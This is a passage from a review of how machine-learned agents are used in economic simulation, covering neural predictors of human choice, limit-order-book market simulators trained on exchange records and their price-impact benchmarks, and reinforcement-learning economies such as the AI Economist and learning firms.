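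Critics suspect that Centaur's predictions depend mostly on those earlier choices. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a network can predict the next one without using any information about the task. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat hand-written theories even with no description of the task, but did worse than them on other tasks when its input left out the earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks where it had done especially well. They removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Given that order, Centaur should have predicted "J" every time, but it still predicted the human choices better than the theories did in all four tasks. With only the list of past choices, it beat them in two. Centaur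 did significantly better with the original text, so its predictions depended at least partly on the task.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller language models on the same data and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, eight of these models lost an average of 16 per cent of their advantage over random guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants saw and the results they received with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models lost the rest of their advantage and did slightly worse than guessing. This is good evidence against the claim that past choices alone explain the accuracy, although the vague texts were also unlike anything in the training data, which may have made the loss larger. Liu and Ding's result about instructions still holds in this broader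 set.

### Predicting a choice and running an agent

Even an accurate predictor may behave badly as an agent. In the tests above, the network received the person's real previous choices before each prediction, whereas an agent in a simulation receives its own. If someone picks the left-hand option for 52 rounds and then the right-hand one for 48, the rule "repeat the last choice" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but a simulated agent that starts with the left-hand option and follows this rule never switches.

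Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. In one task, one option paid off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the odds reversed after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did. But when the models were run on their own, Centaur adapted only weakly to the reversal and in some runs never switched, while Llama came closer to the learner's behaviour. In a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

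Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur run on its own in three laboratory tasks, with better results. In the "horizon task", in which people explore more when they have more choices left, it earned an average of 54.1 points against 52.8 for people, and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how often Centaur chose the better option as the rounds ran out, and found little of the human pattern. Both findings can be true, since an agent can match people's average score while timing its choices differently. The timing of choices matters in a simulated economy because prices respond to it.

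None of these researchers put their network into a simulated economy. The closest use is in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), where Centaur replaced people in 50 experiments, with 25 simulated participants in each. Agents built on Google's Gemini model developed theories of choice from the results, and the researchers checked the theories against ten experiments with real people. According to the paper's title, such theories can generalise to humans. But one participant's choices in these experiments did not change what the others faced, as they would in a market. There, an agent that repeated its purchases too often would push up the price, and soon all the agents would face prices unlike those in the training data.

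The amount of computation is another obstacle. The Austrian model of Poledna and colleagues has 8.9 million people. If each made one decision a quarter for three years, a network with 70 billion weights would have to generate about 53 billion decisions for the 500 runs behind a single forecast. Smaller networks would reduce the computation, and Oh and Gobet found that one with 0.6 billion weights could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments.

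### The price of a better fit

The smaller networks did much worse on unfamiliar experiments, and the largest transferred best. All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's trained models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 experiments that were absent from the training data. Adding more participants of the same kind helped little, and Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a collection that is 3.5 times as large and covers a broader range of experiments. It also reports that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes it worse at predicting people, which is a reason to be cautious about using chatbots as simulated households.

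A new policy can also put agents in situations the training data don't cover, which is why the Lucas critique applies strongly to these networks. If a rule contains a readable term for expected house prices, a modeller can see that an insurance scheme would change that term. Nobody can find the corresponding weights in Centaur. Zhu and colleagues' network cannot even take a game with three options per player as input, because it accepts exactly eight payoffs. The formula for noisy choice extends easily to such games, though it may predict them badly.

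*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. The omission matters less in an economic simulation than in psychology, because a simulated shopper only has to buy what a real one would. The mechanism becomes important when the modeller wants to know whether the simulated shopper would still match a real one after a tax change.

Oh and Gobet recommend using such networks as a benchmark instead. A network's accuracy shows roughly how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and the cases where it beats a readable theory show where the theory needs work. Zhu and colleagues used such cases to improve their formula, which closed about two-thirds of the gap in $R^2$ between it and the network. Readable theories may sometimes close the gap completely. Oh and Gobet cite a system called GeCCo, in which a language model writes theories as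 short programs, and report that these programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best hand-written theories.

Modellers who want a network to act as the agent can train it on records from the setting they plan to simulate, which reduces the risk that it will face unfamiliar situations. Financial exchanges are well suited to this because they log every order that traders place.

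## Trading simulators trained on exchange order records

Most stock exchanges keep a limit order book for each share, which lists the unfilled offers to buy and sell it. A trader who sends a limit order sets the worst price they will accept. If nobody will trade at that price, the order goes into the book, and the trader can cancel it at any time. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately with the best offers in the book. The highest buy price in the book is the best bid, the lowest sell price is the best ask, the difference between them is the spread, and their average is the mid-price.

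Suppose buyers are bidding for 200 shares at $10.00, and sellers are offering 300 shares at $10.02 and 500 at $10.03. A market order to buy 400 shares takes all 300 at $10.02 and another 100 at $10.03. The best ask is now $10.03, and the mid-price has risen from $10.01 to $10.015.

Exchanges such as Nasdaq log orders and cancellations, and researchers can replay these messages to rebuild the order book at any instant. This gives millions of examples of a market state and the action a trader took in it. The public records omit who sent each order, so a program trained on them learns how traders behave collectively rather than how any one trader behaves.

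### Traders written by hand

Before researchers trained programs on these records, they mostly wrote the traders' rules by hand. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) is a simulator in which tens of thousands of agents trade through one simulated exchange. The agents send messages modelled on Nasdaq's protocols, and the modeller can set how long each message takes to arrive, so an agent with a slow connection may act on an old price.

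The simplest agents are zero-intelligence traders, who place orders more or less at random. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) collects stylised facts about order books to use as tests of realism. One is that the correlation between the sizes of price changes fades slowly with the time gap $\tau$ between them, roughly as $\tau^{-\beta}$ with $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Others concern how long orders survive, how large they are and how far from the best price traders place them. The paper compares a run of the ABIDES simulator with only zero-intelligence traders to a run with a mixture that also included market makers (who offer to buy and sell at the same time), trend-followers and traders who learn from the order book. The mixture behaved more like a real market, but significant discrepancies remained.

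Some of these facts are poor evidence about behaviour. Vyetrenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which random traders alone reproduced realistic spreads, price movements and market impact (the price change that trading causes). A fact that random orders can produce probably comes from the exchange's matching rules, so reproducing it with sophisticated traders is not evidence that real traders behave that way.

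Platt and Gebbie (2016), in *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?*, tested whether the parameters of a hand-written order-book model can be estimated from prices. Their model has 250 agents who send limit orders and 250 who send market orders. Two of its six parameters control how far from the best price the limit orders are placed. The others control how often each group trades, how often agents cancel orders, and how fast the balance between buying and selling drifts. Platt and Gebbie used the method of simulated moments to fit the model to 2,300 one-minute Johannesburg share prices for the mining company Anglo American. Twenty attempts from different starting points fitted about equally well but gave different parameter values.

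They then fitted the two groups of parameters separately, eight times each. For the two price parameters, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the average estimate covered 2 and 4 per cent of the search range. For the other four, it covered between 19 and 32 per cent. Two parameters are easier to fit than four, and the method gave almost no weight to extreme price changes, so the contrast may be exaggerated. But Platt and Gebbie had found the same pattern in an earlier study of a different model. Its creators had varied the number of high-frequency traders to see how they affected sudden crashes, and that number was one of the parameters that could not be estimated reliably from prices. Both models reproduced the usual stylised facts, so the standard test had not revealed the problem.

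Order records solve part of this problem, since anyone with the records can count how often traders buy, sell and cancel. Working out how those frequencies depend on the state of the order book is harder, and generative models are trained to do this.

### One model for the whole crowd

Coletta, Moulin and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data*, replaced the population of traders with a single "world agent" that produces every order in the market. It is a neural network that represents a probability distribution $F(x\mid y)$ for the next order $x$, given recent market conditions $y$. Each step works as follows:

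1. The program summarises the market in nine numbers, such as the spread, the number of waiting shares, recent price changes and the balance between buyers and sellers. In the example above, buyers account for 200 of the 500 shares at the best prices, a balance of 0.4.
2. The network receives the latest summaries and some random noise, and outputs an order with a type, a side, a size and a distance from the best price.
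3. A draw from a separate distribution sets how long the order takes to arrive.
4. The simulated exchange matches the order, adds it to the book or carries out the cancellation.
5. The program summarises the new book, and the cycle repeats.

If the network outputs the market order for 400 shares, the spread widens from two cents to three. The next order may be an offer to sell at $10.02, which returns the spread to two cents, or another purchase, which pushes the price higher.

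Coletta and colleagues trained their network, the world agent, against a second network that scored how realistic the generated orders looked. They also let it run several steps ahead during training, so that it learned to handle the unusual order books its own errors create. They trained it on three or four days of Nasdaq records per stock and tested it on nine other days. For comparison, they ran ABIDES, with hand-written trading rules, using 5,000 noise traders, 100 value investors, 25 trend-followers and one market maker. The correlation between squared returns faded as the time gap grew in both the real market and the world agent's market, but it rose in the ABIDES market.

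Later systems work more like language models and treat an order much like a word. In *MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a team at Microsoft combined each order's type, price, size and waiting time with the mid-price and the volumes at the ten best prices on each side. The largest version of its order model has 1.02 billion weights, and the training data contained 32 billion orders. A second model generates the overall pattern of trading for the next minute, so a user can steer the simulation towards a scenario such as a jump in price.

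Newer systems differ mainly in how they use the order book. In *M3*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 31.9 billion order events from 800 Chinese stocks. The model receives 100 price levels on each side of the book, but only at the start of each block of orders, so that errors in the simulated book do not feed back into every prediction. *TradeFM* (2026) learns from billions of American transactions without the full book, using only the stream of events that an ordinary participant can see.

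### Scoring the generated orders

Nagy, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *LOB-Bench*, replaced visual comparison of stylised facts with numerical scores. Their program computes a statistic such as the spread in both real and generated data, draws a histogram of each, and measures the distance

$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_b|p_b-\hat p_b|$$

where $p_b$ and $\hat p_b$ are the shares of real and generated observations in bin $b$. The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that do not overlap. If the real spread is one cent 70 per cent of the time and two cents otherwise, and the generated spread is one cent 60 per cent of the time, the distance is 0.1. The program repeats the comparison under particular conditions, for example the spread at each hour of the day.

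LOBS5, a network with 35 million weights, performed best of five models compared on Alphabet and Intel shares. It was trained on records from 2022 and tested on records from January 2023. It beat a 2010 statistical model with random order arrivals on almost every score, though the older model did well on where in the book orders were placed. Every model's errors grew the longer it ran.

LOB-Bench also trains a network to tell real order books from generated ones. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, the network scored 0.83 against LOBS5, the best generator, on Alphabet stock and about 1 against the 2010 model.

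A huge training set does not guarantee an advantage on these measures. Zhang and colleagues compared the distribution of M3's price changes with the real one, on a distance that also runs from 0 to 1. Over 10 seconds, M3 scored 0.122 and zero-intelligence traders scored 0.175. Over two minutes, the zero-intelligence traders were closer to the real distribution, at 0.264 against M3's 0.289. M3 was much better at forecasting. In December 2025, the month after its training data ended, its one-minute forecasts had a correlation of 0.25 with actual price changes, against 0.09 for the best competing method.

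### The response to an order nobody sent

Investors who want to buy a large amount usually split it into many small orders, and economists call the whole sequence a metaorder. Its average effect on the price follows a regularity known as the square-root law:

$$I(Q)=\sigma\,Y\left(\frac{Q}{V}\right)^{\beta},\qquad \beta\approx 0.5$$

Here $Q$ is the size of the metaorder, $V$ is the day's trading volume, $\sigma$ is the daily volatility and $Y$ is a constant of about 0.5. If volatility is 2 per cent, buying 1 per cent of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.1 per cent. Buying four times as much doubles the effect, because new sellers keep refilling the order book. After the buying ends, the price typically loses about a third of the rise fairly soon and about half eventually.

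To be useful for testing trading strategies, a simulator must reproduce how the price responds to a trader's own orders, but this is the hardest property to learn. The records contain only one history, so they don't show what the price would have done if a particular fund had stayed out or another had joined in. Replaying the records does not help, because the recorded traders cannot react to a new order. The data include real metaorders, which are large orders split into many small ones, but not the traders' names, so nothing shows a network that a hundred small purchases came from one buyer. Some of these buyers may also have correctly expected the price to rise. Part of the rise that followed would then have happened without their purchases, and a network trained to predict the next order cannot separate that part from the effect of the buying.

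Early tests of how simulated prices respond to orders looked encouraging. When Coletta and colleagues added a trader who bought 10 per cent of the usual volume within half an hour, the price rose by about 0.5 per cent on average. At 50 per cent, it rose by more than 1 per cent and did not return to its earlier level. Nagy and colleagues compared how the price moved after single events in real and generated data. The curves for LOBS5 were on average 2.45 ticks (the smallest price steps) from the real ones, while those for a larger language-style model were 126 ticks away. Li and colleagues reported that orders added to MarS followed the square-root law, under which the price change grows with the square root of the order's size. Zhang and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.517 for purchases and 0.418 for sales in M3, compared with 0.5 under the law.

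In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to five neural generators trained on eight American stocks from 2022 to 2025. They added metaorders to five stocks in January 2026. Each metaorder had 100 small market orders, which made up a tenth of all market orders while it lasted. For AMD, the generator produced about 400 messages between added orders, or 40,000 in total. The team ran every experiment once with purchases and once with sales and took half the difference, which cancels any drift of its own in the simulated price.

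They also repeated each run "blind". The simulated exchange carried out the added orders, but the network received no sign of them, so the price moved only because the orders used up offers in the book. The price moved at least three times as far in the ordinary runs as in the blind ones, for every model and stock. The networks had therefore learned to react to a metaorder, although nobody had trained them to do so. But they reacted much too strongly:

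| Stock | Exponent $\beta$ | Amplitude $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in real markets | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Microsoft | 0.63–0.86 | 3.1–8.8 |
| AMD | 0.66–0.93 | 2.2–8.6 |
| Alphabet | 0.73–1.21 | 1.7–12.6 |
| Nvidia | 0.97–1.15 | 7.4–19.1 |
| Electronic Arts | 0.84–1.12 | 12–50 |

With an exponent of 1.21, doubling an order's size multiplies its effect by 2.3, compared with 1.4 under the square-root law. The amplitudes are worse, especially for Electronic Arts, the only one of the five stocks not in the training data.

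The price also did not recover credibly after the added orders stopped. In four of the five AMD simulations it kept moving in the same direction. In the fifth it fell back, but that model's price also drifted a long way when nobody added any orders. Requiring the price to recover a third of its rise would have been too strict a test in this set-up, since even replays with a built-in recovery rule reversed only 11 to 19 per cent of the rise on AMD. The generators did not meet that lower standard either.

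Nigmatulin and colleagues think the models lose information about the price before the metaorder began, because most of them train on only 500 messages at a time. Versions with 4,000 messages also failed, but that is still far short of 40,000, so the explanation remains untested. For Alphabet, models with more realistic statistics also tended to react more realistically, but for Microsoft they tended to be further from the square-root law.

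These results cast some doubt on the better exponents for M3 and MarS but do not refute them. Zhang and colleagues used shorter metaorders, of 20 small orders over three minutes, on a different market, and had no blind runs. An exponent by itself is weak evidence that the simulated crowd reacts realistically, because Nigmatulin and colleagues got exponents of 0.73 to 0.81 on AMD from replays with no trained model. The benchmark accepts any generator that produces individual orders, so running M3 through it would show whether M3 is better or had an easier test.

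Until then, profits earned inside a simulator deserve little trust. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning in MarS to train a trading program, whose performance went from 0.06 per cent worse than a simple strategy of evenly spaced orders to between 0.02 and 0.06 per cent better. These gains are tiny compared with the errors in the table, and they were measured in MarS itself.

One solution is to write the market's reaction by hand. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, estimate the rest of their simulator from order data and add a feedback rule that accumulates recent buying and selling, with an influence that fades over time. The simulated price then responds less than proportionally to large orders and partly recovers. This may be the better tool for testing a strategy today, but the recovery is assumed, so it cannot count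 as a finding. *DiffLOB* (2026) uses "counterfactual" in a different sense. Its user chooses a future condition, such as high volatility, and the model generates a matching order book. This could help a bank prepare for a turbulent day, but it does not predict the effect of an investor's own order.

### Separating the crowd into traders

A world agent, which models all the traders together, also cannot show what would happen if the mix of traders changed. A regulator who wants to know the effect of slowing down high-frequency traders can remove some of them from ABIDES, where the traders' rules are written by hand, but a world agent does not represent them separately. However, Platt and Gebbie's results suggest that it may not be possible to infer from prices how many high-frequency traders the simulation should start with.

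Unusual behaviour by a few traders can also make a trained simulator match the real market poorly. Li and colleagues compared simulated and real spreads around cases of market manipulation identified by China's securities regulator. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the similarity stayed above 0.87 in normal periods and fell sharply during the manipulation. They suggest using such drops to detect abuse, but the mismatch would also mislead anyone relying on the simulator during the manipulation.

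Ishbulatov (2026), in *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo*, proposes modelling individual traders again. Many bots would share one trained network, but each would have its own persona, a set of personal and behavioural traits drawn from a distribution learned from real traders. Running the market many times with different draws would produce a range of outcomes, which could be used to estimate the probability of a crash, for example. The plan includes a direct comparison with zero-intelligence traders to test whether the personas justify the added complexity. Ishbulatov has not built the system and reports no results. Learning the distribution would also require records of individual traders, which exchanges usually withhold.

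## Simulated economies whose agents learn by reinforcement

A network trained on order records can only imitate traders in conditions like those on record. In reinforcement learning, each agent instead has a goal, such as profit, and finds out by trial and error which actions achieve it. The modeller has to choose the goal, but no longer has to write the rule or collect examples of it. When a government changes its policy, an agent's goal may stay the same even if the best way to pursue it changes. Farmer therefore considers learning algorithms the most powerful answer that agent-based modellers have to the Lucas critique.

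### Learning from profit and loss

At each step a learning agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, which *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) compares to the treats used to train a dog. According to the paper, unlike in ordinary optimisation, the agent does not know the model it lives in, and in particular does not know how likely each event is to follow from its actions.

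Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, use a simple version for firms. The state has two parts: how far the firm's price is from the market average, and how far its output is from demand. The action is a percentage change in price and in planned output. The reward is the firm's profit after inflation, or −100 if it goes bankrupt. The firm keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, one for each state $s$ and action $a$, of the total reward that will follow. After each step it corrects one entry:

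$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95, so a profit ten steps away counts for about 60 per cent of one today. Suppose the table's entry for cutting the price when stock is unsold is 100. The firm cuts its price, earns 6, and reaches a state whose best action has a value of 110. The new estimate is 6 + 0.95 × 110 = 110.5, so the entry rises by a tenth of the difference, to 101.05.

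A firm that always chose the best-looking action would never discover better ones, so it sometimes acts at random. Firms in this study always act at random in the first training run, but by the 45th they act at random only 1 per cent of the time. When the state is too complicated for a table, a neural network estimates the values or chooses the actions directly.

Learning is harder when several agents do it at once, because each one changes the conditions the others are learning about. A price cut that used to win customers may start a price war after rivals learn to respond.

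### Workers and a tax planner who learn together

The best-known early study is by a team at the software company Salesforce. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, simulated a small world in which four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. Workers differ in how many coins a house earns them. Each worker's reward is the change in its utility

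$$u=\frac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}-L$$

where $C$ is its coins after tax, $L$ is the labour it has done so far, and $\eta$ sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5 and a house pays 21 coins. It adds 2 units of utility for a worker with 100 coins but only about 1 for a worker with 400. If building takes 1.5 units of labour, the first worker builds and the second rests.

A planner, also a neural network, sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally. Its reward is a measure of social welfare, such as equality times total income. To keep the learning stable, Zheng and colleagues introduced labour costs and taxes gradually. They also exposed workers to a wide range of random tax rates before the planner began to optimise, so that workers learned to respond to tax rates in general.

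The skilled workers learned to build houses and the others to gather materials and sell them, although nobody had programmed them to specialise. High earners also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years. If the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins a year and 10 per cent above that, someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax. Someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 50.

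Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates optimal rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. In a simple economy that meets the formula's assumptions, with 100 workers who each decide once how much to work, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates as the formula. In the larger world, the product of equality and income was more than 12 per cent higher under the planner's taxes than under Saez's with four workers, and 8.6 per cent higher with ten. The formula did worse there because it assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else. When the rate on high incomes rose in the simulation, the best builder bought fewer materials, and the workers who sold them earned less even though they paid no tax at that rate.

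These results come entirely from simulation, and Zheng and colleagues say they are not ready for use in real policy. An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), included an experiment in which American participants, in groups of four, played a simplified version of the game for money. Participants played four five-minute rounds, each under a different tax system. The researchers removed trading because they could not design a usable interface for it, and divided the income tax thresholds by three because people earned less than the simulated workers.

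In a first batch of 58 people, the planner's learned tax schedule did about as well as Saez's on the product of equality and income. In a second batch of 57, it did significantly better than all the alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. But the human players often behaved differently from the simulated ones, for example by blocking others' access to materials or trapping them in corners. A tax can work well for two populations that behave differently, so the experiment is better evidence for the tax than for the learned behaviour.

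### Learning firms among rule-followers

Brusatin and colleagues put learning agents into an established macroeconomic model, which Tiziana Assenza and two co-authors published in 2015. It has 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 firms that make machines and 100 that make consumer goods. In the original, a consumer-goods firm follows a short rule. If it sold out and its price was below average, it raises the price. If it had unsold goods and its price was above average, it cuts the price. Otherwise, it keeps the price and adjusts output. Brusatin and colleagues replaced between one and 20 of the 100 firms with learning ones, and found that these learned three strategies:

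| Strategy | Price | Sales | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | Far above average | Very low | One learning firm, shoppers compare only two firms |
| Dumping | Just below competitors | High | One or two learning firms, shoppers compare five |
| "Perfect competition" | Near average | Moderate | Three or more learning firms with a shared table, shoppers compare five |

The learning firms consistently earned more than the rule-followers. Total output rose regardless of how many firms learned, but the economy became more stable only when the learning firms adopted the third strategy. Firms that dumped goods drove some of the rule-followers into bankruptcy, which made output more volatile.

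A programming choice had a large effect on these results. Brusatin and colleagues trained the firms either with one shared table, so that each firm learned from all the others' experience, or with a separate table each. Both versions used the same goal and algorithm. Firms with separate tables divided into groups that followed different strategies. They earned higher profits than firms with a shared table, and the economy was less stable. A modeller asking whether smarter firms would stabilise the economy would get different answers from the two versions, and the study has no data on real firms to show which is more realistic.

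Brusatin and colleagues call the learning firms "fully rational", which overstates what they can do, because each observes only two numbers and treats its competitors as part of the environment. Their success also depends on having at least 80 competitors that never change their rule. Real firms would probably respond if they kept losing customers to a competitor that was dumping.

### Households that rediscover the textbook answer

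Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025), in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, started from the real business cycle model, a standard equilibrium model in which changes in technology cause booms and recessions. Each learning household observes some facts about itself and the economy, then chooses what share of its wealth to consume and how much to work. Its reward in each period is

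$$\log c+b\,\log(1-\ell)$$

where $c$ is consumption, $\ell$ is the share of time spent working and $b$ is the value of leisure.

The simplest version, with one household and machines that wear out completely each period, has an exact solution, in which the household consumes 65.8 per cent of its wealth. The learning household came close to this after about 10,000 steps. When machines lasted longer, its choices agreed with those from the software economists normally use.

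Gabriele and colleagues then simulated 20 households in a version of Per Krusell and Anthony Smith's 1998 model, in which households differ only in their luck with employment. To solve the original, Krusell and Smith assumed that next period's total capital is a linear function of this period's. With the learning households, the relationship was almost perfectly linear even though the simulation did not assume it. Wealth was somewhat more equal than in the original, with a Gini index of 0.18 against 0.25 (0 means perfect equality).

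The method also makes it easy to add differences between households. When Gabriele and colleagues let the return on savings vary from one household to another, the Gini index rose to 0.33, and to 0.61 when the variation was larger. In the second case, the households with the lowest return learned to live "hand to mouth", spending nearly everything they had. Equilibrium modellers often have to assume this behaviour, whereas here the households learned it. But Gabriele and colleagues had set these households' return on savings to zero, which gave them almost no reason to save.

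This success creates a dilemma for anyone who wants learning to replace hand-written rules. A household that learns the optimal choice is the same rational household that equilibrium modellers already use, so it provides no new evidence about people. Learning is still a faster way to solve complicated models, and the largest, with 529 households, took about two hours to train on one processor. If the agents don't reach the optimum, their behaviour depends on the learning algorithm, and the modeller then needs evidence to support that algorithm.

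Algorithms do perform differently in practice. In Gabriele and colleagues' tests, one algorithm kept performing well with up to 529 households, while another did poorly in large populations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a study by Tohid Atashbar and Rui Aruhan Shi in which some training runs failed when households cared a great deal about the distant future. A simulated household that saves too little may therefore be short-sighted by design, or its training may have failed.

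### Fitting the limits on rationality

Evans and Ganesh (2024), in *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take the second side of the dilemma and estimate from data how far people fall short of the optimum. Agent $i$ chooses a rule $\pi$, a probability for each action, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(U_t-\lambda_i\,D(\pi\,\|\,q)\big)\Big],\qquad D(\pi\,\|\,q)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

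$U_t$ is the ordinary reward and $q$ is the agent's prior, or what it would do without thinking. $D$ measures how far the rule departs from the prior, and $\lambda_i$ sets the penalty for departing. An agent optimises fully if $\lambda_i=0$ and follows its prior if $\lambda_i$ is very large.

Suppose option A pays 10, option B pays 8, and the agent's prior is to pick each with equal probability. If $\lambda$ is 1, always choosing A gives 10 minus a thinking cost of 0.69, or 9.31. Choosing A 88 per cent of the time pays 9.76 on average with a thinking cost of only 0.33, which leaves 9.43, the most this agent can get. If $\lambda$ is 10, the agent chooses A only 55 per cent of the time. For a single decision, this is the noisy-choice formula that Zhu and colleagues used for strategic games, with $\lambda$ as the inverse of their $\eta$, but with a prior added. If $\lambda$ is 1 and habit gives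 B a prior probability of 80 per cent, the agent chooses A 65 per cent of the time instead of 88.

To let agents differ, Evans and Ganesh draw each $\lambda_i$ from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so they fit only two numbers however many agents there are. One network controls all the agents and takes $\lambda_i$ as an input. The agents are limited both during and after training, because the best reply to an imperfect opponent differs from the best reply to a perfect one. For example, rock beats someone who always plays scissors, but an agent that had practised only against perfect players would have no reason to learn this.

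Evans and Ganesh fitted $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to three kinds of laboratory experiment:

- In a supply-chain game, two shops order from a supplier who has 90 units and shares them in proportion to the orders. Each shop needs 50 and can order up to 100. Both should order 100, since a shop that ordered 70 against a rival's 100 would get only 37. The 30 students' most common orders were between 60 and 80.
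- In games from 1963, two or three firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The equilibrium is 20 units each for two firms and 15 for three. At most a fifth of the choices matched it.
- In a crop market with negative feedback, 36 people forecast prices, which varied much more than they would have if everyone had rational expectations.

The table gives the errors on data left out of the fitting.

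| Experiment | Rational equilibrium | Learning agents without limits | Agents with fitted limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Two competing firms | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Three competing firms | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Crop market | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In every experiment, agents who differed in their limits fitted best. This is the strongest link between reinforcement learning and human behaviour among these studies, although the two rivals were easy to beat because neither had an adjustable parameter for mistakes. Evans and Ganesh did not compare their method with a noisy-choice formula fitted directly, without reinforcement learning, which might have done nearly as well in games this small.

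The held-out data also came from the same experiments, and Evans and Ganesh fitted $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for each game. The tests therefore do not show that a person has a stable $\lambda$ that a modeller could carry from one market to another. People in the 1963 games chose round numbers such as 15 and 25 more often than the fitted agents did. A prior that favoured round numbers reproduced this, but Evans and Ganesh added it after seeing the data and left it out of the comparison.

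### Training again under a new policy

Farmer proposes training agents under the old policy and again under the new one, and treating the difference in their behaviour as people's response to the change. For example, households in the Washington housing model kept their fixed spending rule under a limit on loans, but households that learn might start saving for a larger down payment.

Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *ADAGE* that most learned rules work only under the policy in force during training. Like Zheng and colleagues, they avoid repeated training by making the policy one of the agent's inputs. In one test, a single network that took a dealer's preference between profit and market share as an input behaved much like five networks, each trained for one preference. In another, a tax on changing position made a simulated market less volatile in seven of nine settings.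 These tests show that the method works in simulation, but the study's only human data came from the crop-market experiment, in which no policy changed.

Zheng and colleagues go further and say that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". This is true in the narrow sense that their workers change what they do when taxes change. But the critique is about whether a model predicts how real people will adapt, and there are several reasons to doubt that learning agents adapt as people do.

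The reward is itself an assumption. In Zheng and colleagues' model, workers' reward depends only on coins and effort, and Brusatin and colleagues' firms treat bankruptcy as a loss of exactly 100. Equilibrium modellers make similar assumptions about preferences, so neither approach has an advantage here. The fitted limits may also change with policy, since people may think harder about a decision when a policy raises the stakes. A $\lambda$ fitted under the old policy would then be wrong under the new one.

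The choice of algorithm matters too. Farmer argues that the many learning algorithms often lead to similar behaviour. This is right where they all find the same optimum, as in the simplest business-cycle model. In Brusatin and colleagues' economy, however, sharing a table was enough to change the firms' strategies.

Simulated agents also need far more experience than people get. The workers in the 2020 version of *The AI Economist* trained on 400 million samples. If each sample is one time step, that is four million tax years. Brusatin and colleagues' firms trained for 500,000 steps, which would be almost 1,400 years even if a step lasted only a day. Real taxpayers have a few years to adjust, though they can also read the new rules or ask an accountant. Comparing two fully trained populations leaves out this adjustment, which is often what a government most needs to forecast. *Structural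 Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to solve three standard equilibrium models, notes that its agents would have to update their behaviour continuously, as events happened, to describe how people learn. They now update it only after observing a whole set of simulated price histories.

### Games that never settle

Farmer's comparison also assumes that training eventually settles. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, studied how often learning settles in two-player games. They began with a simple form of learning, in which players take turns and each makes the best reply to the other's last move. Play stops at an equilibrium if it reaches a pair of moves that are best replies to each other, and cycles if it returns to an earlier pair, as in rock-paper-scissors.

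In one example, each player has four moves, and the game has one equilibrium and one cycle in which each player alternates between two moves. The estimated chance that the players never settle is the number of moves per player in cycles, divided by that number plus the number of equilibria. Here that is 2/(2+1), or two-thirds.

Pangallo and colleagues then generated 1,000 games with random payoffs and 20 moves per player, and started each from 100 different points. They simulated six learning algorithms that are more realistic, including reinforcement learning and several others supported by experiments with people. The simple estimate explained more than 75 per cent of the variation in how often each algorithm failed to settle. Cycles become common when games have many moves and when one player's gain tends to be the other's loss. With 10 moves and a correlation of −0.7 between the two players'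 payoffs, only 2.7 per cent of games have no cycles.

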